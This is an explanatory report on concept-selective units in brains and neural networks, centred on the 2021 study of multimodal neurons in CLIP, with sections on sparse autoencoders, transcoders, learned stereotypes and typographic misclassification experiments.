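# Abstract concept features in neural networks, from CLIP's multimodal neurons to multilingual language models

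## What is an abstract concept feature, and why did researchers hope to find one?

An abstract concept feature is a component of a neural network's activity that responds to one subject, such as a person, a city or an emotion, whether the network receives it as a photograph, a pencil sketch, a printed name or a sentence in Korean. Researchers reported features of this kind in an image model in 2021 and later in large language models, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The findings drew attention because a network would be much easier to check if its parts corresponded to familiar ideas. The features also resembled responses neuroscientists had already found in the human brain.

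### Concept cells

When considering surgery for epilepsy that drugs do not control, surgeons may implant electrodes deep in the patient's brain for a week or more to find where the seizures begin. Fine wires at the electrode tips can record the firing of individual cells while the patient is awake. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) used such recordings to study the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. Eight patients took part, with 21 sessions in total of about half an hour each.

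In a screening session, each patient looked at about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. For each picture that had set off a response, the researchers showed three to eight views of its subject in a later session, chosen to differ as much as possible in clothing, size and angle. Every picture appeared six times, for one second each time. A neuron's firing counted as a response only if it exceeded the resting average by five standard deviations and included at least two spikes, or electrical pulses.

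The wires yielded 993 signals, 343 from single cells and 650 from small clusters of cells that the analysis could not separate. Only 132 responded to any picture, and these responded to an average of 2.8% of the pictures. Of the 132, 51 responded to different views of the same person or thing. The researchers tested this by lowering the response threshold in steps and counting how many pictures of the subject passed (hits) and how many other pictures passed (false positives). A signal that separates the two groups perfectly scores 1, and one that responds at random scores about 0.5. The median among the 51 was 0.94.

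One cell responded to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, but very weakly or not at all to the other 80 pictures. A cell in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman (but not to other Catwomen) and the letters of her name. A face and a written name share no visual property that could explain this. Only 8 of the 132 responded to both a subject and its written name. One cluster responded to the Sydney Opera House, the words "Sydney Opera" and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house. These cells seem to have responded to what the patient believed the building was.

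Cells like these are often called "grandmother cells". The name comes from a story the neuroscientist Jerry Lettvin told students at MIT, about a surgeon who erases the idea of "mother" from a patient's brain by removing several thousand cells, and then moves on to grandmothers. In popular use, the term now means a cell that responds to one thing and nothing else, and Quian Quiroga and colleagues rejected that reading of their data. Some of the signals they recorded responded to two different people. Half an hour of pictures also covers only a tiny part of what a person can recognise. And if each cell responded to only one thing, a hundred or so pictures would be very unlikely to include it.

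Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) quantified that last argument in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*. They estimated from the rate of responses in 34 sessions that a cell responds to about half a percent of the things a person knows. In an adult who recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects, each cell would then respond to 50 to 150 of them, and about five million cells would respond to each object. Both the number of objects per cell and the number of cells per object are probably too high, because the wires miss silent cells and the patients saw mostly familiar subjects.

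The usual name is now "concept cells", but a commentary on *The Value of Failure in Science*, Barwich's article about the history of the idea, argues that concept cells and grandmother cells are the same, because scientists define both as invariant and multimodal. The disagreement is partly about what "grandmother cell" means. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) notes that some versions of the grandmother cell respond to several categories, but most strongly to one.

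Researchers disagree about what the cells respond to. The Aniston cell later responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in a television series, and *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (2014) takes this as support for the view that such a cell may represent a related idea that the sight of Aniston brings to mind. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, attribute such cases to associations a person has formed through experience. They also reject a recent proposal that some of the cells respond to visual similarity, arguing that the experiment behind it showed each picture only once and used a lenient threshold for counting a response. Quian Quiroga led the 2005 work, so he is not a neutral judge of it. His co-author on that work, Gabriel Kreiman, has come to doubt this line of research, according to *Neuron Interpretation*, a set of course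 notes by Feucht and Bau (2024). The basic observation has nonetheless recurred. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports 314 signals that responded to exactly one picture, 86 of which also responded to the matching written name.

### Neurons, layers and features

An artificial neural network does arithmetic in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before and turns it into a new list. A neuron is one entry in such a list, together with the weights that produce it. In an example from Feucht and Bau, the previous layer outputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron with the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results to get 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. If the total had been negative, the neuron would have output zero. Two more neurons in the same layer, with different weights, output 1.57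 and 0, so the layer's activations are 0.67, 1.57 and 0.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and most researchers assume that it corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. A single neuron is the simplest direction. If the first number rose whenever a picture contained snow, the first neuron would be a snow feature by itself. But the network could also represent snow by raising the first and second numbers together in a fixed proportion, and anyone who inspected the neurons one at a time would miss it. In this report, a "unit" is any single component a researcher has chosen to study, whether a neuron or one of the extracted features described below.

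*Zoom In*, an OpenAI essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), is the best-known statement of the hope that features would make sense to people. It presents three claims as speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and that people can study and understand them rigorously. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand. The third, called universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained for different tasks.

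Their examples came mostly from InceptionV1, an image classifier. One of its neurons detects cars, and its strongest connections come from neurons that detect wheels in the lower part of the picture and windows in the upper part. Someone who knows what those earlier neurons respond to can read the weights as a description of a car. In general, a weight between two units can be interpreted only by someone who knows what both units represent. Explaining a network feature by feature therefore requires most features to be understandable, because a single incomprehensible feature leaves uninterpretable weights in every circuit it belongs to.

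Olah and colleagues had strong evidence for some simple cases. They offered seven separate arguments that certain neurons detect curves. They generated images that excite such a neuron as much as possible, and got curves. When they rotated a curve, the neuron stopped responding and another, tuned to the next orientation, became active. They even set the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their understanding of how it worked, and the result behaved much like the original. Their evidence for universality was only anecdotal, chiefly that curve detectors appear in four well-known vision networks. They also wondered whether brains and artificial networks might arrive at the same features. An artificial counterpart to the Halle Berry cell would be a much more striking similarity than a shared curve detector, and a year later researchers reported neurons of that sort in a model called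 CLIP.

### How CLIP learns

Earlier image classifiers learned from images that people had labeled by hand using a fixed list of categories. Over 25,000 workers annotated 14 million images for ImageNet, the standard collection, according to *CLIP*, OpenAI's own account of the model. CLIP instead learned from 400 million pairs of images and accompanying text already on the internet.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) built CLIP from two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. The score for a picture and a caption is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is high when they point in nearly the same direction. Each training step uses 32,768 picture-caption pairs, which give a little over a billion possible combinations of a picture with a caption. Training adjusts both encoders so that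 the original pairs score high and the other combinations score low. The trained model can then sort pictures into categories it wasn't specifically trained to recognize. For example, a user can write "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and choose the caption that scores higher with a given picture.

This way of training rewards the image encoder for ignoring surface form. A photograph of a lighthouse and a watercolour of one share few pixels, but both are likely to come with the word "lighthouse", so an encoder that represents what they have in common will score better. Feucht and Bau raise this point to caution against comparing CLIP with the brain. They argue that a model with this objective has to map pictures to high-level meanings to succeed, so the only surprise is that single neurons carry some of those meanings.

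### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Olah and colleagues described one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they found no subtle property that the three share. Polysemantic neurons make a circuit very hard to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

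Their explanation was superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has neurons. A space with *n* dimensions can hold only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds specifically to cars in one layer, and in the next it spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear together, later layers can still tell them apart. On this account, the understandable features exist as directions that each involve several neurons, and researchers need a way to find those directions.

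A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding them. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained such auxiliary networks on the activations of small language models. The autoencoder takes a list of activations *x* and rebuilds it as a weighted sum of learned directions:

x ≈ c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

Each *f* is a dictionary feature, a direction from a large learned set called a dictionary, and each *c* is the strength with which that direction is present. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the total of the strengths. The penalty drives most strengths to zero, so only a few directions account for any given input. Researchers don't specify the features in advance, but label them after training. On an automated measure of how well a short description fits, these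 features scored higher than single neurons and several older methods, although the advantage had almost vanished by the final layer.

A sparse autoencoder describes a network's state at one point, but not the steps between states that make up a circuit. An early dictionary feature connects to a later one through a block of ordinary neurons, and because each feature typically involves very many of these neurons, tracing the connection means following them all. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) avoided this problem by using transcoders. A transcoder receives the same input as the block and learns to reproduce the block's output, with sparse features in between. Its training objective is otherwise the same as a sparse autoencoder's.

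This gives a simple formula for the direct effect of an earlier transcoder feature on a later one. The effect is the earlier feature's activation on the present input multiplied by a fixed number that depends only on the weights and is the same for every input. Dunefsky and colleagues use an imaginary case to show why the fixed number is needed. An experimenter finds that, in one sentence, a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature. An experiment on that sentence alone cannot show whether English surnames would have done the same, or whether the later feature ever stays off when the Polish surname feature is active.

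Transcoders have since grown large. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) applied transcoders with 163,840 features each to the Qwen-3 language models. Another variety, the cross-layer transcoder, learns to predict contributions to the outputs of all later blocks instead of just one, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains.

### Three meanings of "features track human concepts"

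The claim that a network's features correspond to human concepts can mean three different things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

The labelling claim, that people can describe most features in ordinary words, is the weakest. To test it, researchers collect the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and look for a pattern. Dunefsky and colleagues did this for 50 random transcoder features and 50 random autoencoder features, without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. These results are encouraging, but the samples are small and the researchers judged the features themselves. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) automates the judgement by giving a vision-language model the 20 images, out of 50,000, that activate a neuron most strongly and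 asking whether one concept explains them all. Both methods examine only the strongest activations, so a unit could pass and still respond to something quite different at moderate strength.

Cunningham and colleagues used a stricter test. A language model wrote a description of a feature, then used only that description to predict how active the feature would be on other text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Among the first five features of one layer, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which means that description was worse than none at predicting the feature's activity.

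The more demanding matching claim is that a labelled feature picks out the same things as the human concept it is named after. The match depends on both specificity, which is how reliably the named subject is present when the feature is active, and sensitivity, which is how reliably the feature is active when the subject is present. One of Cunningham and colleagues' features is active almost exclusively on apostrophes, at least at high strength, but it misses many of them because other features cover the apostrophes in words like "I'll" and "don't". The label "apostrophe" is therefore fair, even though the feature matches the concept poorly. Dunefsky and colleagues describe a feature that they read as one for Polish surnames, based on the five word fragments that activate it most: *oglu*, *owsky*, *zyk*, *chenko* and *kowski*. But *oglu* is a Turkish ending and *chenko* a Ukrainian one, so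 the label doesn't cover all five fragments.

Evidence that a label fits a neuron or feature has to come from inputs chosen to prove the label wrong, such as pictures of someone other than Halle Berry as Catwoman, and from examples of the concept that weren't used to choose the label. Researchers can run more of these tests on networks than on patients. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) points out that the patient with the Aniston cell saw only about 100 images, whereas a small enough network can be tested on every possible input. A large language model has too many possible inputs for that, but the number of tests is still limited by budget rather than by a patient's stamina.

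A feature can also be easy to describe even though hardly anyone had a concept for it before researchers found it. InceptionV1 contains neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of a small patch and blur on the other, which helps the network find the edges of objects against an unfocused background. Olah and colleagues had not expected these neurons and were confused by them at first.

The use claim is that the model computes its answers with its features. Observation alone cannot establish this, because a unit might become active at every picture of snow and still have no effect on the rest of the computation. A researcher has to change the unit and watch the output. Ablation switches the unit off. Feucht and Bau describe a scene classifier whose accuracy on ski resorts fell by 9 to 10 percent when a single "snow" unit was removed. Steering sets a feature's activation by hand, up or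 down. Activation patching copies activations from one input's run into another's. Cunningham and colleagues ran a model on a sentence about Alice and Bob and on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", then copied features across to see how few it took to move the model's prediction towards the second version. By contrast, the electrodes in the 2005 study only recorded activity, so the study could establish what the cells responded to but not what the patient's brain did with the response.

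A transcoder is a substitute for part of the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) repeats Chris Olah's warning that it may predict the original's output accurately without using the same internal mechanism. A circuit traced through a transcoder therefore directly describes only the transcoder, and researchers need to intervene on the original network to find out whether it works the same way.

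## What did the 2021 study find inside CLIP?

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that single neurons in CLIP's image encoder respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and written words. They called these neurons multimodal. The encoder takes only images as input, so the written words are always text within an image, such as a shop sign or a word typed on a blank background.

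The team examined the last convolutional layer of the image encoder in four CLIP models and found multimodal neurons in all of them. Most of the detailed results come from RN50-x4, a mid-sized model whose last layer has 2,560 neurons. A neuron in a convolutional layer is a filter that the network applies at every position in the picture, as Feucht and Bau explain, so it produces a small map of responses instead of one number.

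### From top pictures to blind labelling

Goh and colleagues first ran a large set of pictures through the model and looked at those that activated each neuron most. Goh and Michael Petrov came across the first multimodal neuron, the Spider-Man neuron, this way. These pictures can be misleading, though, because they may share several features while the neuron responds to only one.

Feature visualisation helps with this problem. The researcher starts with an arbitrary image, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, and adjusts the pixels to increase it. Repeating the calculation and adjustment produces patterns that raise the neuron's activation.

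Many CLIP neurons respond to such different kinds of picture that an ordinary visualisation mixes them into nonsense or shows only one. The team therefore developed a version that aims at a chosen theme, such as faces, logos or lettering. They gathered pictures of the theme and trained a simple classifier to tell them from other pictures, using the activations of an earlier layer. They then searched for the image x that maximises

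f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

Here g(x) is the list of earlier activations, f computes the neuron's activation from that list, and w holds the classifier's weights. The gradient ∇f gives the effect of each earlier activation on the neuron, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The second term therefore rewards earlier activations that both fit the theme and excite the neuron. A face produced this way shows what sort of face excites the neuron, but it can't show that faces excite it more than logos do, because the researcher chose faces as the theme.

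To find out which words a neuron responds to, the team rendered English words as images, fed them to the image encoder and listed the words that activated the neuron most strongly.

These methods all focus on what activates a neuron most strongly. For three neurons, the team also studied the full range of activity, from strongest inhibition to strongest excitation. They divided this range into equal steps and collected a fixed number of images for each, checking millions of images to fill the extreme steps. Nick Cammarata then sorted the images, more than 1,500 in all, into categories without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. From these labels, the team estimated the probability that an image at each level of activation belongs to a given category.

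That measures specificity but reveals little about sensitivity, as Goh and colleagues point out. If a neuron failed to respond to half of all pictures of its subject, those pictures would have near-zero activations, as would a vast number of unrelated ones, so a small sample from that level would probably include no pictures of the subject. Blinding protects the counts from the labeller's expectations, but the labeller chose the categories with a hypothesis about the neuron in mind.

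### Spider-Man and Donald Trump

The Spider-Man neuron is number 244 in RN50-x4. It responds to photographs of people in the costume, to comic-book drawings of the hero, to spiders and spider-themed icons, and to the printed word "spider". It also responds to heroes and villains from half a century of Spider-Man comics and films. For comparison, a neuron that detects people in InceptionV1, the older image classifier, responds to photographs of faces, but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

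The contrast with the older network is clear, but neuron 244 matches the human concept of Spider-Man less closely than its name suggests, because it also responds to ordinary spiders. The Halle Berry cell, by comparison, did not respond to other Catwomen. The team labelled three neurons level by level, but not the Spider-Man neuron, so there is no estimate of how often its strong responses involve the hero.

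About 650 labelled images were used to estimate what CLIP's Donald Trump neuron responds to. Over 90% of the images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations had to do with Trump. These included photographs, caricatures and effigies. The neuron also responds to his political symbols, such as "Make America Great Again" hats, and more weakly to people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

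The team also searched the web for pictures of public figures speaking at a microphone, discarded any without a clear view of the face, and compared the neuron's typical activation for each person. Activation was highest for Trump, and for the others it roughly followed the researchers' own sense of how closely people connect them with him. This is some evidence about the neuron's sensitivity, although a clear photograph of a face is an easy case.

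While labelling, the researchers noticed that images about black and gay rights gave the neuron strongly negative activations, but they had only four such images. They therefore took the top ten results of an image search for "black rights" and the top ten for "gay rights", without looking at the activations first. Most of these images had activations about three to six standard deviations below zero. These values were measured before the network replaces negative numbers with zero. The pattern reflects something about what the neuron's weights have picked up from the training data, but the size of a negative value does not itself affect CLIP's answers, because later stages receive zero for any negative value.

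Trump was the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a neuron in every CLIP model. Which other people have one varies from model to model, apparently depending partly on chance and partly on how often they appear in the training data and how strongly the public reacts to them. OpenAI collected that data in 2019, and the team suspects that data from 2016 would have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron too.

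The vast majority of people CLIP can recognise have no neuron of their own. The model represents them with combinations of neurons, often related ones. For example, the Trump neuron's weak response to Pence is part of how the model represents Pence. The team found no Jennifer Aniston neuron, but a neuron for the television series *Friends* responds to her.

Some places also lack a neuron of their own. OpenAI reported in its announcement of the findings that CLIP can often tell that a photograph shows San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood. But the researchers found no San Francisco neuron, and the city did not break down neatly into units such as "California" and "city". They concluded that the information must lie in some direction or more complicated structure spread over many neurons, which a list of only the well-labelled neurons would miss.

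### Regions of the world

Some neurons respond to many things associated with one part of the world, including the names of its countries and cities, its architecture, clothing and wildlife, its public figures, and the faces of its most common ethnic group. Many of these neurons also respond selectively to their region on an unlabeled world map. The regions range in size from the west coast of the United States to the whole northern hemisphere, whose neuron also responds to moose and coniferous forest.

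Goh and colleagues estimated the number of region neurons by looking at the five English words that activated each neuron most. For 64 neurons in RN50-x4, or 2.5% of the layer, all five words were explicitly geographic. This count misses cases such as a Canada neuron that responds to "hockey", so the team also estimated how many of the remaining neurons were regional and arrived at about 4%, roughly a hundred neurons. A looser definition would give as much as 8%. Many other neurons respond mainly to something else but also to a region. A neuron for entrepreneurship responds weakly to California on a map, and one for cold responds to the Arctic.

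A regional neuron may not respond to everything in its region. The Europe neuron responds to the names of European cities, but the general United States neuron usually doesn't fire when a more specific one, such as the West Coast neuron, does. Its label is reasonable, but it has poor sensitivity as a detector of the United States.

RN50-x4 has three neurons for different parts of Africa. Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images for one of them, which they call the East Africa neuron, although the word that activates it most is "Ghana", which is in West Africa. It responds most strongly to flags, country names and other national symbols. Its medium-strength responses, which are much more common, are mostly to people of African descent. Goh and colleagues suggest that this is because a flag is strong evidence of a region but rare, while a person's appearance is weak evidence but available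 in any picture of people. A description based only on the images that activate the neuron most would be accurate for only a small fraction of the time it is active.

### How many of the neurons make sense?

The team also described neurons for emotions, religions, holidays, brands, seasons, colours, fictional worlds, art styles and the number of times an object appears in a picture. A few neurons respond to spelling, such as one for words ending in "-ing". To estimate how common interpretable neurons are, Goh and colleagues classified a sample of 50 from the last layer. They judged 76% interpretable and 18% polysemantic but with interpretable parts, and they could not explain the remaining 6%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the 76% figure is wide, from 64% to 88%.

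This is evidence for the labelling claim, though the judges had every reason to look for meaning. It doesn't establish how many neurons are multimodal, because a neuron can be easy to describe and still respond to only one medium. Axios' *Seeing like an AI* (2021) reports Goh as saying that a majority of CLIP's neurons show signs of multimodality, but it gives no figure.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how well people could predict what excites individual units in nine vision networks, including a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder. More than 1,900 online workers took part. Each saw nine pictures that strongly excited a unit and nine that did the opposite, then chose which of two new pictures excited it more. Workers were right about 80% of the time when the new pictures came from the extremes,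 compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell steeply when the new pictures were slightly less extreme, from the 99th percentile of activation.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested units from many layers, so their overall results don't describe the last layer in particular. In both CLIP models they tested, people understood units in later layers much better than units in earlier ones, so Goh and colleagues had probably studied the most understandable part of the network.

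In other versions of CLIP, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) found that a neuron typically stood for several concepts, often unrelated, such as ships and cars. Their paper, *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, studied models whose image encoder is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and passes information between them. They measured what a neuron contributes to the final list of numbers that CLIP compares with captions, rather than what activates the neuron. They then approximated that contribution as a sum of the lists CLIP produces for various words and phrases. One neuron matched descriptions of a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a bullmastiff.

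Gandelsman and colleagues' method can assign up to 128 descriptions to a neuron, which accounts for some of that variety. But they also used the overlaps to generate pictures that CLIP misclassified, which would have been hard if the overlaps were an artefact of the method.

*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) examined the same question in the last layer of RN50x16, a larger relative of the RN50-x4 network that Goh and colleagues studied. After this layer, several "attention heads" each combine the neurons' outputs differently to produce the final list. If a neuron meant one thing to the rest of the model, a single direction should capture its contribution to that list. When the researchers replaced every neuron's contribution with its best single direction, accuracy on the ImageNet test fell from 70.7% to 66.9%. When they allowed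 one direction for each pairing of a neuron with a head, accuracy did not fall. For instance, one pairing of a butterfly neuron with a head responded most to clothing with butterflies on it. A single direction per neuron therefore nearly captures its contribution, but the neuron is a slightly coarser unit than the ones the model uses.

Dictionary features may do better than neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scored units in a vision-transformer CLIP by how similar the images that activate them are to one another, and human judges agreed with the score in 79% of comparisons. The best original unit in each layer scored 0.01, while the best dictionary feature scored at least 0.57, even when the dictionary was no larger than the layer. However, most of the original units were entries in the running total to which all the transformer's layers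 add. A network has less reason to align its features with those entries than with the neurons Goh and colleagues studied, so the low score doesn't contradict the 76%. But it does mean the 76% shouldn't be applied to CLIP models in general.

Even in RN50-x4, many neurons are polysemantic, and some combine subjects that have an apparent link, unlike InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron. Goh and colleagues found a neuron for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another for actors and velociraptors. They call a neuron "conjoined" when its subjects overlap superficially, here in spelling, and it also responds to each subject more broadly. Conjoined neurons might be left over from early in training, when the model could not yet tell the words apart, or they might be an efficient way to pack concepts together. Because so many overlaps are possible, Goh and colleagues could not rule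 out coincidence.

### How neurons combine

CLIP recognises far more things than it has neurons, so it must use neurons in combination. To study these combinations, the team first trained a simple classifier on top of the image encoder. It sorted pictures into the ImageNet categories using a weighted sum of neuron activations, with only about three neurons per category on average. Its five best guesses included the right category 56.4% of the time. This is poor by modern standards, but random guessing among the thousand categories would achieve only 0.5%.

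Each category used so few neurons that the researchers could read all the weights. A neuron for birds counts towards bald eagles, magpies and albatrosses, and one for string instruments counts towards violins and banjos. The groups roughly resemble the hierarchy from which ImageNet takes its categories, although CLIP was never given that hierarchy explicitly. Goh and colleagues suggest that such a hierarchy may be universal in learning systems. A simpler explanation is that captions often contain words like "bird" and "dog", which would train the image encoder to represent the broader groups. The classifier also used less conventional groups, including one for things found in or near water.

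For emotions, they used CLIP's own text encoder. Leaving aside where things are in the picture, they approximated the score for a picture and a caption as

score = (xᵀWt) / (‖x‖ ‖t‖)

where x is the list of last-layer neuron activations for the picture, t is the text encoder's list for the caption, and W is a table of fixed weights. The denominator only corrects for the lengths of the two lists. For any caption, the product Wt gives one weight per image neuron, so it shows which neurons in a picture would count for or against that caption.

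The team calculated these weights for sentences such as "I am feeling jealous", using a standard list of emotion words from psychology, and then selected the few neurons that best distinguished each word from the others. Jealousy was a "success" neuron plus a "grumpy" neuron, boredom was "relaxed" plus "grumpy", and surprise was "celebration" plus "shock". "Intimate" combined a soft smile with a heart and had a negative weight for a neuron that detects sickness. Some of the selected neurons represented objects, such as the lightning neuron in "powerful".

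These formulas are neater than the raw results because the team removed by hand the neurons that respond to particular letter pairs or word pairs. But the team also tested the formulas by raising the activation of the top neuron for each emotion while the model processed a blank image. The score for the corresponding emotion word rose. This is steering, and it supports the claim that CLIP uses these neurons when it matches pictures to emotion words. The test covered only the top neuron in each formula, and only its effect on the score for a blank image.

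Goh and colleagues also summarised all the emotion words with a few underlying factors. Two factors roughly reproduced the main axes psychologists use, valence (how pleasant a feeling is) and arousal (how intense it is). Seven factors nearly reproduced a well-known division into happy, surprised, sad, bad, disgusted, fearful and angry, except that a group related to affection replaced disgust.

This map's resemblance to psychology may have more to do with how English speakers use emotion words than with anything the image encoder has learned about faces, because no pictures were used to make it. Each emotion's weights come from multiplying the text encoder's list for a sentence by the fixed table. The emotion words also came from work on "feeling wheels", the kind of diagram the map resembles.

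### Foreign words and prejudices

Some of CLIP's neurons respond to the same meaning in several languages, even though OpenAI filtered the model's training captions to keep only English. A "positivity" neuron responds to pictures of the words "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", and also to "Congratulations" and the Indonesian "Selamat". The researchers found no example of this outside the Latin alphabet. Pictures of Arabic, Chinese or Japanese text activate the neuron for the corresponding region, so the model recognises the script but apparently not the meaning of the words. Goh and colleagues suggest that more text in Latin-alphabet languages may have slipped through the filter, or that a network that already recognises the letters may need fewer examples to learn a new language, but they don't settle which is right. Their evidence consists of individual examples, not a count of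 how many neurons respond across languages.

Other associations are prejudices learned from the internet. One neuron responds to pictures of the words "Terrorism" and "Attack" and also to "Islam" and "Muslim". To check whether the association extended beyond this neuron, the team compared the whole layer's responses to pictures of different words. They subtracted the average response to 10,000 English words from each response to remove what all pictures of black text on white have in common. "Terrorist" then had a cosine similarity of 0.52 with "Muslims", higher than with any other word that did not contain "terror".

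The emotion formulas had similar problems. "Accepted" included a neuron for LGBT symbols, "confident" included one for overweight people, and "pressured" included one for Asian culture. OpenAI's announcement also describes a neuron that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. "I think you definitely see a lot of stereotyping in the model," Goh said, as quoted in *Researchers are peering inside computer brains. What they’ve found will surprise you* (Kahn, 2021).

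A neuron for a sensitive subject is not necessarily a sign of prejudice. Goh and colleagues point out that their "toxic" neuron, which responds to hate speech, might help CLIP match a hateful picture with a caption that refutes it. The terrorism neuron is different because it also links a religion to terrorism. This matters for the matching claim because a person could look at the neuron's strongest images, label it "terrorism" and be right about most of them, even though the neuron also includes that link.

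### Topic features and inverse grounding

Goh and colleagues thought the term "grandmother neuron" was too narrow, because the neurons respond to associated things as well as to their main subject. They worried that "concept neuron", the term used for cells in the brain, would lead people to read too much into an artificial one. They preferred to think of the neurons as a visual version of the "topic features" found in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that related words have similar lists. A topic feature for mornings would respond to "breakfast" as well as "dawn", and CLIP's morning neuron does respond to pictures of breakfast.

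The 2021 study compared words' nearest neighbours in CLIP with those in an older word embedding. In the older embedding, the words closest to "France" are other countries, such as Austria and Belgium. When the study used CLIP's responses to pictures of words, the closest words included "French", "Paris" and "Notre", which come up in the same context as France. "Francis" was also on CLIP's list, presumably because of its spelling.

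However, the Aniston cell in the brain also responded to a co-star, so association by itself does not distinguish CLIP's neurons from brain cells. The more obvious difference is in the evidence. The team could show a CLIP neuron millions of pictures, far more than any patient could look at, and found responses to much more than the named subject.

Goh and colleagues suggest that CLIP's image network has topic features because it was trained with captions. Researchers often hope to "ground" a language model, which means connecting its words to the world by training it on something other than text, such as images. The team describes CLIP as a case of "inverse grounding", in which a vision model acquires abstract features through its connection to language. Language models tend to learn topic features anyway, so for the two encoders' outputs to agree, either the text encoder would have to give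 up those features or the image encoder would have to develop visual equivalents.

Goh and colleagues also examined an earlier experimental version of CLIP that had learned to predict captions word by word instead of matching them to pictures. Its features looked much the same, which supports a role for captions in general rather than for CLIP's particular way of using them. But both versions learned from captions, so a direct test would require training the same image network on the same pictures without any text. The article doesn't include that comparison, and Goh and colleagues acknowledge that earlier vision models may contain multimodal neurons nobody has noticed.

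## Do CLIP's neurons respond to a concept or to its written name?

CLIP's Spider-Man neuron responds to pictures of spiders and to the printed word "spider". It may represent the concept of a spider, with pictures and words as two kinds of evidence for it. Or it may just add the outputs of two detectors, one for what spiders look like and one for the letters of the word.

If the neuron represents a shared concept, a written word should activate it through the word's meaning. Related words should activate it too, and the effect of a word printed on a picture might depend on how close its meaning is to what the picture shows. If the neuron only combines a detector for the written word with one for the pictured object, the word and the picture should act independently, and researchers should be able to remove the influence of one without affecting the other. Under either account, a written word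 can make CLIP identify an object that isn't there.

### Written labels on pictures

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read and suggested testing whether text could override the rest of a picture. Goh and colleagues began by putting wrong handwritten labels on everyday objects, which often changed how the model classified them. To measure the effect, they printed a word at the same eight places on each of 1,000 pictures from ImageNet's validation set. Without the words, a simple classifier trained on the image encoder's neurons classified 74.2% of the pictures correctly. They counted a success when adding the word changed the classifier's top answer to the target category.

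| Printed text | Target category | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

Apart from these four results, Goh and colleagues report a best success rate of 97%, with around 7% of the pixels changed. These rates are not typical of words in general, because the researchers selected text that worked. They found "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs by looking for neurons that were sensitive to particular text, and "shark" by trying short category names one after another.

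The word "meow" probably produced the answer "Siamese cat" by activating neurons that also help to identify pictured cats, since the classifier learned its weights from photographs and "meow" is not a category name. This fits the shared-concept account, but a joined detector could also respond to the string "meow" if the word and the animal often appeared together in training. The neuron behind the "trash" attack isn't a clean example of a single concept, because it responds to necklaces as well as to waste containers and the words "trash", "waste" and "garbage".

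The researchers also wrote that these attacks work only on models with multimodal neurons. This doesn't follow from the success rates alone, because the classifier adds up contributions from many neurons. One neuron for the word and another for the object could cause the same mistake.

### The Stroop effect and its limits

In the Stroop effect, named after a 1935 study, people are slower and make more mistakes when they name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Goh and colleagues gave CLIP pictures of such words to classify by colour, and its error rate was very high. CLIP only loosely resembles people here, because it cannot take longer over a difficult picture to get it right. People in the experiment also know to name the ink, whereas a caption such as "a photo of X" could refer to either the colour or the word.

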